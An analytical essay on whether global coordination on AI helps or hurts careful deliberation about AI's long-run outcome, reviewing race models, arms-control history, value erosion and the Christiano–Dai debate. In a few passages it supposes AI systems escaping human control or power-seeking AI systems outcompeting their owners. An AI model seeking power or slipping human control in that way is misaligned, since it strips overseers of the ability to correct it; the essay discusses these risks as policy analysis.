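# Does global coordination help or hurt the chance that reflective deliberation shapes the outcome of powerful AI?

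## The question, its terms and its parts

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments and developers to manage the technology together, through agreements, shared limits and common institutions. Its supporters usually defend it on safety grounds, because they want AI systems to stay under human control and fear a race in which everyone neglects precautions. A less familiar question is whether coordination between states would give careful thought a larger or smaller part in the long-run outcome. This matters because, if AI becomes powerful enough to determine the course of events for centuries, a great deal depends on who makes the decisions and how carefully they have thought about what they want.

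Suppose the United States, China and a few dozen other states sign a treaty that slows the most advanced AI by ten years. Companies can use the decade to study systems they would otherwise have rushed to market, and parliaments and publics can use it to argue about what the systems are for. But the treaty also needs a council to set the limits and inspectors to check compliance. The governments on the council gain a say that they lacked when a handful of laboratories made the decisions. Some of those governments already know what they want and have no intention of reconsidering it, and the treaty gives them more power to get it.

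Whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship does not settle how reflective it will be about AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at a White House summit in September 2026, China's president Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while President Donald Trump resisted curbs. That is weak evidence about which of them would think harder if he had more time, because a government that is behind in a race has an interest in speed limits, however it plans to use the extra years, and the government in front has the opposite interest.

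### Kinds of coordination

Coordination here means binding or dependable joint action by states or developers. This includes unwritten understandings that all sides reliably keep, but not communiqués that change nobody's conduct. Kinds of coordination differ a good deal in how much power they redistribute.

Shared rules transfer the least control, because each state or company keeps its own AI programme and accepts common duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. Even so, whoever administers the rules can gain from them. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, for a US-led international forum that would set global standards and make following them a condition of access to the technology. Countries that depend on American models would then have a strong reason to follow the standards,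 whether or not they helped write them.

A pause is a joint halt, or a joint ceiling, on developing certain systems. It makes a technical lead less valuable and so makes whatever else a state may have, such as population, territory or an army, relatively more valuable. In a joint project, several states pool computing power and staff to build advanced AI in one place, which makes seats on the project's board very valuable. A voting body decides by counting seats or votes, perhaps with vetoes for some members, so its charter directly sets how much influence each member has. A world government would also command force that no single state could resist. Real proposals mix these forms. For example, a pause with inspectors and a council that votes on when to lift it combines three of them.

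### Reflection, influence and lock-in

Reflective deliberation means working out what one wants and believes by learning, argument and revision, before acting irreversibly. The timing matters because a government that sees its mistake only when it can no longer undo it has learned too late. The case for reflection rests on the premise that people who keep learning and listening are more likely to catch their own errors. It does not guarantee a good answer, since a person can think for decades and still arrive at a cruel view. Some philosophers build on that premise when they propose a "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity debates what is good before it takes steps it cannot reverse.

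An unreflective actor is a person, group or state that would use its influence to promote the values it now holds, without first going through such a process. Examples include a company founder who settled on a vision of the future at twenty-five and never reconsidered it, and a ruling party that punishes discussion of its doctrine. An elected parliament can also act unreflectively just after a terrorist attack. Actors can be more or less unreflective, and unreflective actors exist under every kind of regime. Whether authoritarian governments reflect less than technology companies is therefore a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

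Influence can be economic, which comes from owning capital, computing power or technology, or political, which comes from votes, seats, vetoes, office or command of force. In AI, economic influence has so far been stronger. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions. It cites industry estimates that the largest data-centre operators would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. When the British government founded what is now its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, it committed £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. But spending is a poor measure of who can overrule whom. Görgen recounts that a single American executive order in June 2026 took one of the most advanced models off the world market.

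Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, as its preferred term for AI, so its statements about "SI" often concern systems that companies already sell. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks, the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

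Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change the prevailing values or rulers for a very long time. The possibility of lock-in is the reason for asking the question now. As long as decisions stay reversible, later and perhaps wiser people can correct them, so a few years without reflection do limited damage.

### Compared with what

The effect of coordination depends on what would have happened without it. Coordination is usually compared with a race between companies and states in which nobody dares to slow down alone. A treaty looks good compared with that race, but less good compared with other alternatives.

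One alternative to a treaty is a world of national rules. Görgen argues that the United States is building its governance of AI this way, through executive power and company blueprints, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed mandatory outside testing of every model above a certain amount of computing power, with legal authority to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body that would receive new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. If such rules worked, they would allow some time for thought without giving any foreign government a say in them, and a treaty would have to improve on them rather than on an open race. It would be even harder for a treaty to improve on a world in which one careful developer was so far ahead that it could wait without losing its lead.

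Timing also complicates the comparison. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) holds that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. If so, the realistic alternative to a treaty now may be one that frightened governments draft in a hurry later.

### Keeping the accounts

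Arguments on this subject often talk past each other because one side is thinking about time and the other about power. A small formula keeps them apart. It is a home-made accounting device and not a result from the literature:

$$R = p \times \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here *R* is the part that reflection plays in the outcome, and *p* is the chance that human choice settles the outcome at all. *p* is less than 1 because AI systems could escape human control, a catastrophe could prevent that choice, or value erosion could occur, meaning that people gradually lose what they care about as competition rewards whoever gives it up. Each actor *i* has a share of influence *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the shares add up to 1. *r<sub>i</sub>*, between 0 and 1, measures how far that actor reflects before using its influence.

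Write the values after coordination with a prime. With *p* fixed, the change in the sum then splits exactly into two pieces:

$$\sum_i w'_i r'_i - \sum_i w_i r_i = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,r_i + \sum_i w'_i\,(r'_i - r_i)$$

The first piece is the composition effect, the change in reflection that comes from influence moving between actors. The second is the room effect, the change that comes from the same actors having more or less time, safety and reason to reflect. Either can be positive or negative.

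An invented case has two actors, a group of companies and a group of governments. In a race, the companies hold 0.7 of the influence and the governments 0.3. The companies reflect a little (0.3) and the governments hardly at all (0.1), so the sum is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. A treaty then evens out the shares at 0.5 each, and the slower pace raises reflection to 0.5 among the companies and 0.2 among the governments. The new sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Moving influence to the less reflective group lowered the sum by 0.04, but the increase in reflection raised it by 0.15, for a net gain of 0.11.

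Other numbers reverse the result:

| Invented case | Shares (companies, governments) | Reflection (companies, governments) | Sum | Composition | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Treaty | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Treaty, time mostly wasted | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Treaty, governments take nearly everything | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.23 | −0.12 | +0.11 |

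With two actors, the composition effect is the amount of influence that moves multiplied by the gap in reflection between the loser and the gainer. In the first treaty that is 0.2 × 0.2. A modest transfer between actors who are about equally thoughtless therefore does little harm, and the same transfer would help if the governments were the more reflective group. For composition alone to make the first treaty a net loss, the companies' share would have to fall below about 0.13. The room effect is much easier to spoil, because the actors need only fail to use their time. The choice of baseline can also change whether the treaty helps or hurts. In a world where careful companies hold 0.9 of the influence and reflect at 0.5, while the governments still reflect at 0.1, the total is 0.46, which is higher than the treaty's 0.35.

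*R* also depends on *p*, the chance that human choice settles the outcome. If *p* is 0.5 in the race and 0.6 under the treaty whose signatories waste their time, then *R* is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.120 in the race and 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 under the treaty. Reflection plays a larger part under the treaty, even though the people in charge reflect less on average, because people are more likely to be in charge.

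Nobody can measure these quantities even to one decimal place. The formula is useful mainly for finding out which number two people disagree about. It leaves out vetoes, which let an actor block a decision whatever its share. It also uses shares from a single moment, though a treaty's institutions may go on gathering influence for decades. The split between composition and room depends on which shares are used to weight the gains in reflection. Using the old shares would give −0.06 for composition and +0.17 for room, with the same total.

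### International coordination by December 2026

By early December 2026 the US and China, the two leading AI powers, had a channel and were holding talks on AI, but they had no binding limits. At their September summit they agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained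 how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House credits them with signalling a willingness to talk, but notes that the UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology and that its search for consensus tends to weaken agreements. It also sees an obstacle to any enforceable deal in China's inability to accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded their own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

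The most ambitious plan under discussion was the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30 and hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The plan would set shared rules, without a pause or a voting body. Burnham said of AI that "its future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", yet the G20 also includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers face no competitive elections. His government is seeking this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business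 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to take part. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

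## How racing reduces the time and safety needed for reflection

The main argument for coordination is that a race leaves nobody enough time to reflect or enough safety to act on their conclusions. A developer that wants to slow down and consider what its system is for has to expect a rival to use the delay to get ahead. If every developer expects this, all of them go faster than any of them would like. In the formula above, the race lowers *p*, because systems built in a hurry are more likely to escape human control, and it lowers each *r*, because anyone who stops to think risks falling behind. Competition can also cause value erosion, a slower kind of damage, if it lasts long enough to change what people care about.

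### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

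A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. To find the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *ε* × *se*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

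$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

When two teams race with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each chooses *s* = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, since it wins half the races and half of its wins succeed. If both took full precautions, each would expect 1/2. But each team would then have an incentive to cut safety, because a small cut would gain it twice as much from winning more often as it would lose from the added risk of disaster.

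The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Less enmity reduces the danger in every column. Extra teams increase it, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, when they reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging projects and, when the situation is especially dangerous, agreeing to leave the equilibrium together.

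Racing becomes more dangerous when teams know how their progress compares, because a team that learns it is behind takes risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. This complicates treaties, which usually depend on each side knowing what the other is doing.

The result rests on the strong assumptions that safety and speed trade off one for one, that the winner takes everything, and that teams choose once and cannot respond to their rivals. In practice, a controllable system may also be a better product. The result also depends heavily on *µ*. At *µ* = 2, skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that two hostile teams with no information choose complete safety without any agreement. The model does not include time, so it bears on *p*, the chance that people stay in charge, and only indirectly on how long they have to think.

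### Races with a clock

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in a slower takeoff people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives. When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

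Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Only the comparison is a result, and it depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps accumulating at a good rate while everyone waits. The rule would also have to be drastic. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent of computing power delays arrival by only about four months, because the total stock of computing power doubles every six months. Delaying arrival to 69 months requires a share below a tenth of one per cent, so a treaty that adds four years would be close to a ban at the start.

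Milder measures reduce the risk much less in this model. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety but could still go as fast as it liked, the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent. When one company slows down unilaterally, its rivals only partly match it.

However, some races could end without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level.

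| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; the firms cannot keep to a safe pace for good |
| From there up to (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or a safe pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | A safe pace; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. A difference of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. Coordination is easy in this case because each firm only needs to be convinced that the other will reciprocate. If the hazard were below 0.5, somebody would have to force the firms to slow down. Since the firms count only their own lost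 profits, a hazard that is "low" for them could be far too high for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from *Racing to the Precipice* about information. When a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, a safe pace becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The conclusions differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* move only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish cheating. A treaty with inspectors is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model if the parties can respond to what the inspectors find.

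Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) directly models this kind of competition between two states, each of which chooses to race or pause, and calculates the cost thresholds at which pausing is in a state's own interest.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. For instance, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent.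 In an exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. The effect of being behind is statistically fragile, and players risked only their own winnings. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that racers provoke each other, but little evidence of how they would treat a shared catastrophe.

### Hostility and whose values count

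A race may also change what the competitors want AI for. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take over AI development, or at least work closely with the companies. He argued that the more hostile governments were to one another, the more readily they would treat AI as a weapon and gamble on safety.

Hostility would also lead the winner to consider fewer people's values. Tomasik suggests that in a cold war, Americans would balk at including the Chinese in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He thinks the pure version of the proposal would probably correct this, because more enlightened Americans would count Chinese values too. He is less hopeful about cruder democratic decisions. A victor that decides the future by a quick domestic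 vote never has to hear objections from the people it defeated, and hearing objections is a large part of reflection.

Racing also interferes with debate inside each country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing diverts time and money from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to discuss the risks properly.

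The best argument for racing is that a big enough lead gives the leader time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work. The 2013 model partly supports him. When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions. But only one side can have the lead, and while the racers are close together, pursuing it makes them reckless. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan works only if China lets the United States pull ahead without attacking and Washington then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

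They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American companies that stand to gain from it. If they are right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than the models imply, and some of the expected benefit of a treaty might come without one. But they warn that China could start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is.

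### Futures that nobody chose

A race can leave people with little to decide even if it never ends in disaster. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per area than hunting and gathering, so it could support more people. When growing populations led farmers to fight hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. A band that refused to farm for this reason would probably lose its land to people who did. Assadi argues that nobody chose agriculture, so he rejects Jared Diamond's description of it as the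 worst mistake in human history.

Something similar could happen with AI. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to be better at their jobs and lose any traits that give them no market advantage. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they lose the ability to have conscious experiences. If the actors later stopped competing to reflect, they would start from values that competition had already changed, so a late pause may be worth much less than an early one.

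Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a single ruler. Assadi gives the small-scale example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors without being overrun. The Andaman Islanders, for example, could go on living as hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

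If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability has a lower limit:

$$P(\text{unchosen future}) \geq P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M)$$

Here *W* is world government, *M* is multilateral coordination and *D* is defensive advantage, and the calculation sets aside extinction and AI takeover. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 should give an unchosen future at least a 28 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Assadi's point that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions.

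Each condition gives somebody the power to choose, but the conditions don't ensure that the choice is reflective. A careless council of states would satisfy the second condition as fully as a thoughtful one. In the formula, the conditions raise *p* but don't change *r*. The defensive condition doesn't require any coordination, and Assadi himself warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of global tyranny.

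Competition need not select against altruism, according to an argument Assadi reports, which Carl Shulman made in 2012 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano elaborated in 2013. People with unselfish values can compete as hard as anyone while they have to, then act on their values once they are safe from rivals. Assadi notes that this works only if a period of safety eventually arrives and people are willing to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future. The strategy also seems to work better for some values than for others. Helping strangers can be postponed for centuries, if the wish to help them survives that long, but the hunter-gatherers could not have farmed for a while and then gone back to foraging, because the population would have grown far too large to feed that way.

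How fast values erode is also uncertain. Many modern countries keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi replies that today's wealth may be temporary, and that technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient customs. Both replies concern the long run, so over the next few decades value erosion is a weaker reason for coordination than the race for AI, unless digital minds speed up the erosion.

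### Whether agreements buy time

All of this assumes that governments can slow a technology by agreement, and the record is discouraging. Ted Greenwood, who studied nuclear arms control, concluded in 1986, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that no agreement had held back a technology that the United States wanted and could pursue while the agreement lasted. He thought the SALT II treaty might have limited how many separately aimed warheads the Soviets put on existing missiles. In 1990 he called the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty arguably more significant, but it too stopped only one application of a technology that both sides already had.

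Greenwood's test is hard to pass because governments seldom agree to give up what they badly want. An agreement may still help by stopping two rivals from building something that each wants only because the other might get it. But his finding is discouraging for an AI treaty, since both leading powers want the technology for reasons besides their rivalry.

States have restrained some technologies. Tomasik points to bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and Assadi to the campaign against CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that the success of arms control depends on whether a limit is politically feasible and how desirable it is, with a weapon's military value weighed against the horror it inspires. *arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) puts most agreements somewhere between success and failure. The Chemical Weapons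 Convention has had violators, and the INF and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties worked for a time and then collapsed. A temporary success might be enough for reflection, since those two treaties each lasted about three decades, far longer than the 69 months in Gan's slow takeoff.

AI does badly on both of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, because its military and commercial value is enormous and compliance is hard to check. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant but have no comparable way to examine an AI model. It adds that American controls on advanced chips failed to stop China, where the chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year. That example is limited evidence about voluntary agreements, because Washington imposed the controls on an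 unwilling rival, and two governments that both wanted a limit would not try to get round it in the same way. But CNAS (2022), the think tank where Scharre is director of studies, observes that states need arms control most in times of intense military competition, when it is hardest to get.

A trade is one way to get around the lack of trust. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The country that is behind can still threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the reward for being ahead is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

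However, sharing knowledge can also speed up AI development, as Tomasik noticed early. Bostrom had argued that racing teams would be less safe because they wouldn't share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they also wouldn't share what they learned about making it more capable, which would slow them all down. He could not tell which effect was larger. Under Gan's equations, if pooling knowledge doubled research productivity and nobody cut back on computing power, the 18-month takeoff would last about 11 months. A joint project that didn't limit its speed could therefore leave less time for reflection than a race would.

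Gan finds an opposing effect. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing, and in the model all of them slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. An agreement to share safety research while capping capability research would avoid the problem, as long as the parties can tell the two apart.

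So far nobody has agreed to a cap. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan expects it not to slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls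 to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The November understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in major military action is a more modest kind of restraint. The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay favours limits like this because they need little trust, since an army whose machines can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first. Such limits could prevent an accidental war, which would be very valuable, but they don't slow the development of AI.

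## Whether reflection gets worse when competition stops

If states agreed to stop racing, people would have more time to think, but they might not use it well. Competition punishes some kinds of bad thinking. An army that believes its own propaganda loses battles, and a company that misjudges its customers loses money. Without that pressure, the extra time, which supporters of coordination count as a gain, could do more harm than good. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, debated this at length in 2021.

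### Competing through machines

Christiano wanted to "decouple" deliberation from competition. In his usage, deliberation includes learning about the world, talking to one another and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. People do both at once, and competition distorts their deliberation. A community that has to win fights changes into one that is good at winning them. It hands decisions to whichever AI is available first, whether or not it trusts that AI's judgment, and adopts ideologies because they spread well. Christiano expected competition to accelerate over the next hundred years as AI systems compete on people's behalf.

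The obvious remedy is a pause. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob agree to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want. They would also have to halt any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later, because Alice could otherwise use the ceasefire to build factories and come out stronger. Christiano left open the possibility of such a pause, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap. He also expected conflict between people who want a pause and people who would rather decouple deliberation from competition, because many pauses would shift the balance of power.

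Decoupling lets competition continue while protecting reflection from it. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI system make money for them, keep them safe and, if necessary, fight. The systems have to be aligned, meaning they do what their owners intend. Since the systems soon compete far better than people can, it hardly matters whether Alice and Bob take part, and they can reflect at their own pace. Once Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her system how to use the influence it has built up. If the systems shield their owners well enough, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach shouldn't depend much on the competition. People could try a weak version of this without AI by competing now and reflecting later, but years of competing would have changed them by then.

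The plan fails if alignment fails. If the most competitive AI systems are ones that seek power for themselves, Alice has to build one to keep up with Bob, and she eventually has to compete with it too.

Persuasion is a problem even with aligned systems, and Christiano didn't think he could solve it cleanly. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, but each also has a motive to mislead the other and play on the other's fears. Whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the other, so the pressure to race returns within the deliberation. They could think separately for a long time, but then they would stop learning from each other, and each would have reason to suspect that the other had turned hostile. They could also agree on rules against manipulation, preferably before either suspects the other of breaking them.

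Bargaining also gets harder. While nobody knows who will win, Alice and Bob both have a reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. But their machines compete much faster than the two of them can negotiate. By the time they are ready to agree, it may be clear that Alice is vastly more powerful and no longer needs the deal. Christiano suggested that both could avoid learning the result until they had reached an agreement, or that the winner could later divide resources according to a careful prediction of what the two would have agreed to beforehand. He called these ideas weird. Even a plan meant to work without a pause therefore needs some early coordination, because it is easiest to get people to promise to share before anyone knows who will win.

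### Dai's objection

Dai asked whether deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. In his account, today's standards of argument and evidence came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. Perhaps very few people know how to deliberate well without such pressure.

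He also proposed a way that standards could decay. People hold beliefs partly to show others what kind of person they are, just as they wear certain clothes. Beliefs about what counts as a good argument can work this way too, so they may change as fashions do, with no tendency to improve. In the past, some groups happened on effective habits and spread them by outcompeting their neighbours. If the competition ends, the drift continues and nothing corrects it. New technology adds to the drift when it unintentionally upsets old habits, as cable news and social media did.

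Decoupling might remove the motive for thinking as well. Much of what people say and think serves to raise their status, advance their careers or attract allies and mates. If AI assistants take over the competition for these things, Dai could not tell what would happen to the discussion it had been driving.

As evidence of decay, he described what he had seen in the United States. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, people close to him had become certain that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. These are anecdotes from a period of fierce competition between parties and between states. They support the claim that good habits can decay quickly, but not that peace causes the decay.

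Dai used to think that with strong global coordination, humanity could take centuries or millennia to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He became more pessimistic as he came to see moral change as unstable, driven less by philosophers making gradual progress than by people competing to display virtue. His father had lived through the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of political persecution that Mao Zedong launched in China in 1966, and used to tell him to look out for the next one. Dai worried that a similar movement could take hold during a long coordinated pause, when humanity could build AGI but was holding off. Its members would be tempted to abandon the pause and build their values into a superintelligence as soon as possible, even at a greater risk of disaster.

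Another participant in that discussion replied that long-term moral trends in rich societies, such as the turn against slavery and torture, tend to resume after interruptions. But a temporary frenzy would be enough for Dai's scenario if it came during the pause. Dai also doubted that the next frenzy would be temporary. During the Cultural Revolution, almost everyone who kept a diary, including his parents, either burned it or had it used as evidence against them. Many people today could not destroy their digital records in the same way. The Cultural Revolution ended when people were exhausted and Mao had died, but Dai feared that, with AI assistance, neither exhaustion nor a leader's death would end the next frenzy.

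The Cultural Revolution, however, is an awkward example for the view that rivalry keeps a society sane, because China's hostile relations with both the United States and the Soviet Union at the time didn't prevent the persecution. At most, rivalry may have helped the country recover, by making the consequences of falling behind hard to ignore. Dai was sceptical that a long reflection would ever happen, but he was pessimistic enough about more direct routes to aligned AI that he thought it might be worth pushing for anyway.

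### What the two men guessed

Christiano saw the disagreement as one of degree, ranging from a rosy view in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out to a pessimistic view in which almost everyone goes wrong and there is no progress without competition. He had already conceded the rosy version, accepting that somebody who never wants to think about what to do with her resources, or a community with hopeless standards of evidence, would normally lose influence to others but would keep it in a perfectly decoupled world. He found it "a bit scary" to rely on such people coming to their senses by themselves.

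But Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding is widespread. He also said that threats of violence and failures of property rights are essential to many of the scenarios where societies do backslide, and that a world that had successfully decoupled would have neither. Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanence, since nobody can observe the far future. He asked why Christiano was so confident that almost everyone would eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas, and what mechanism would make that happen.

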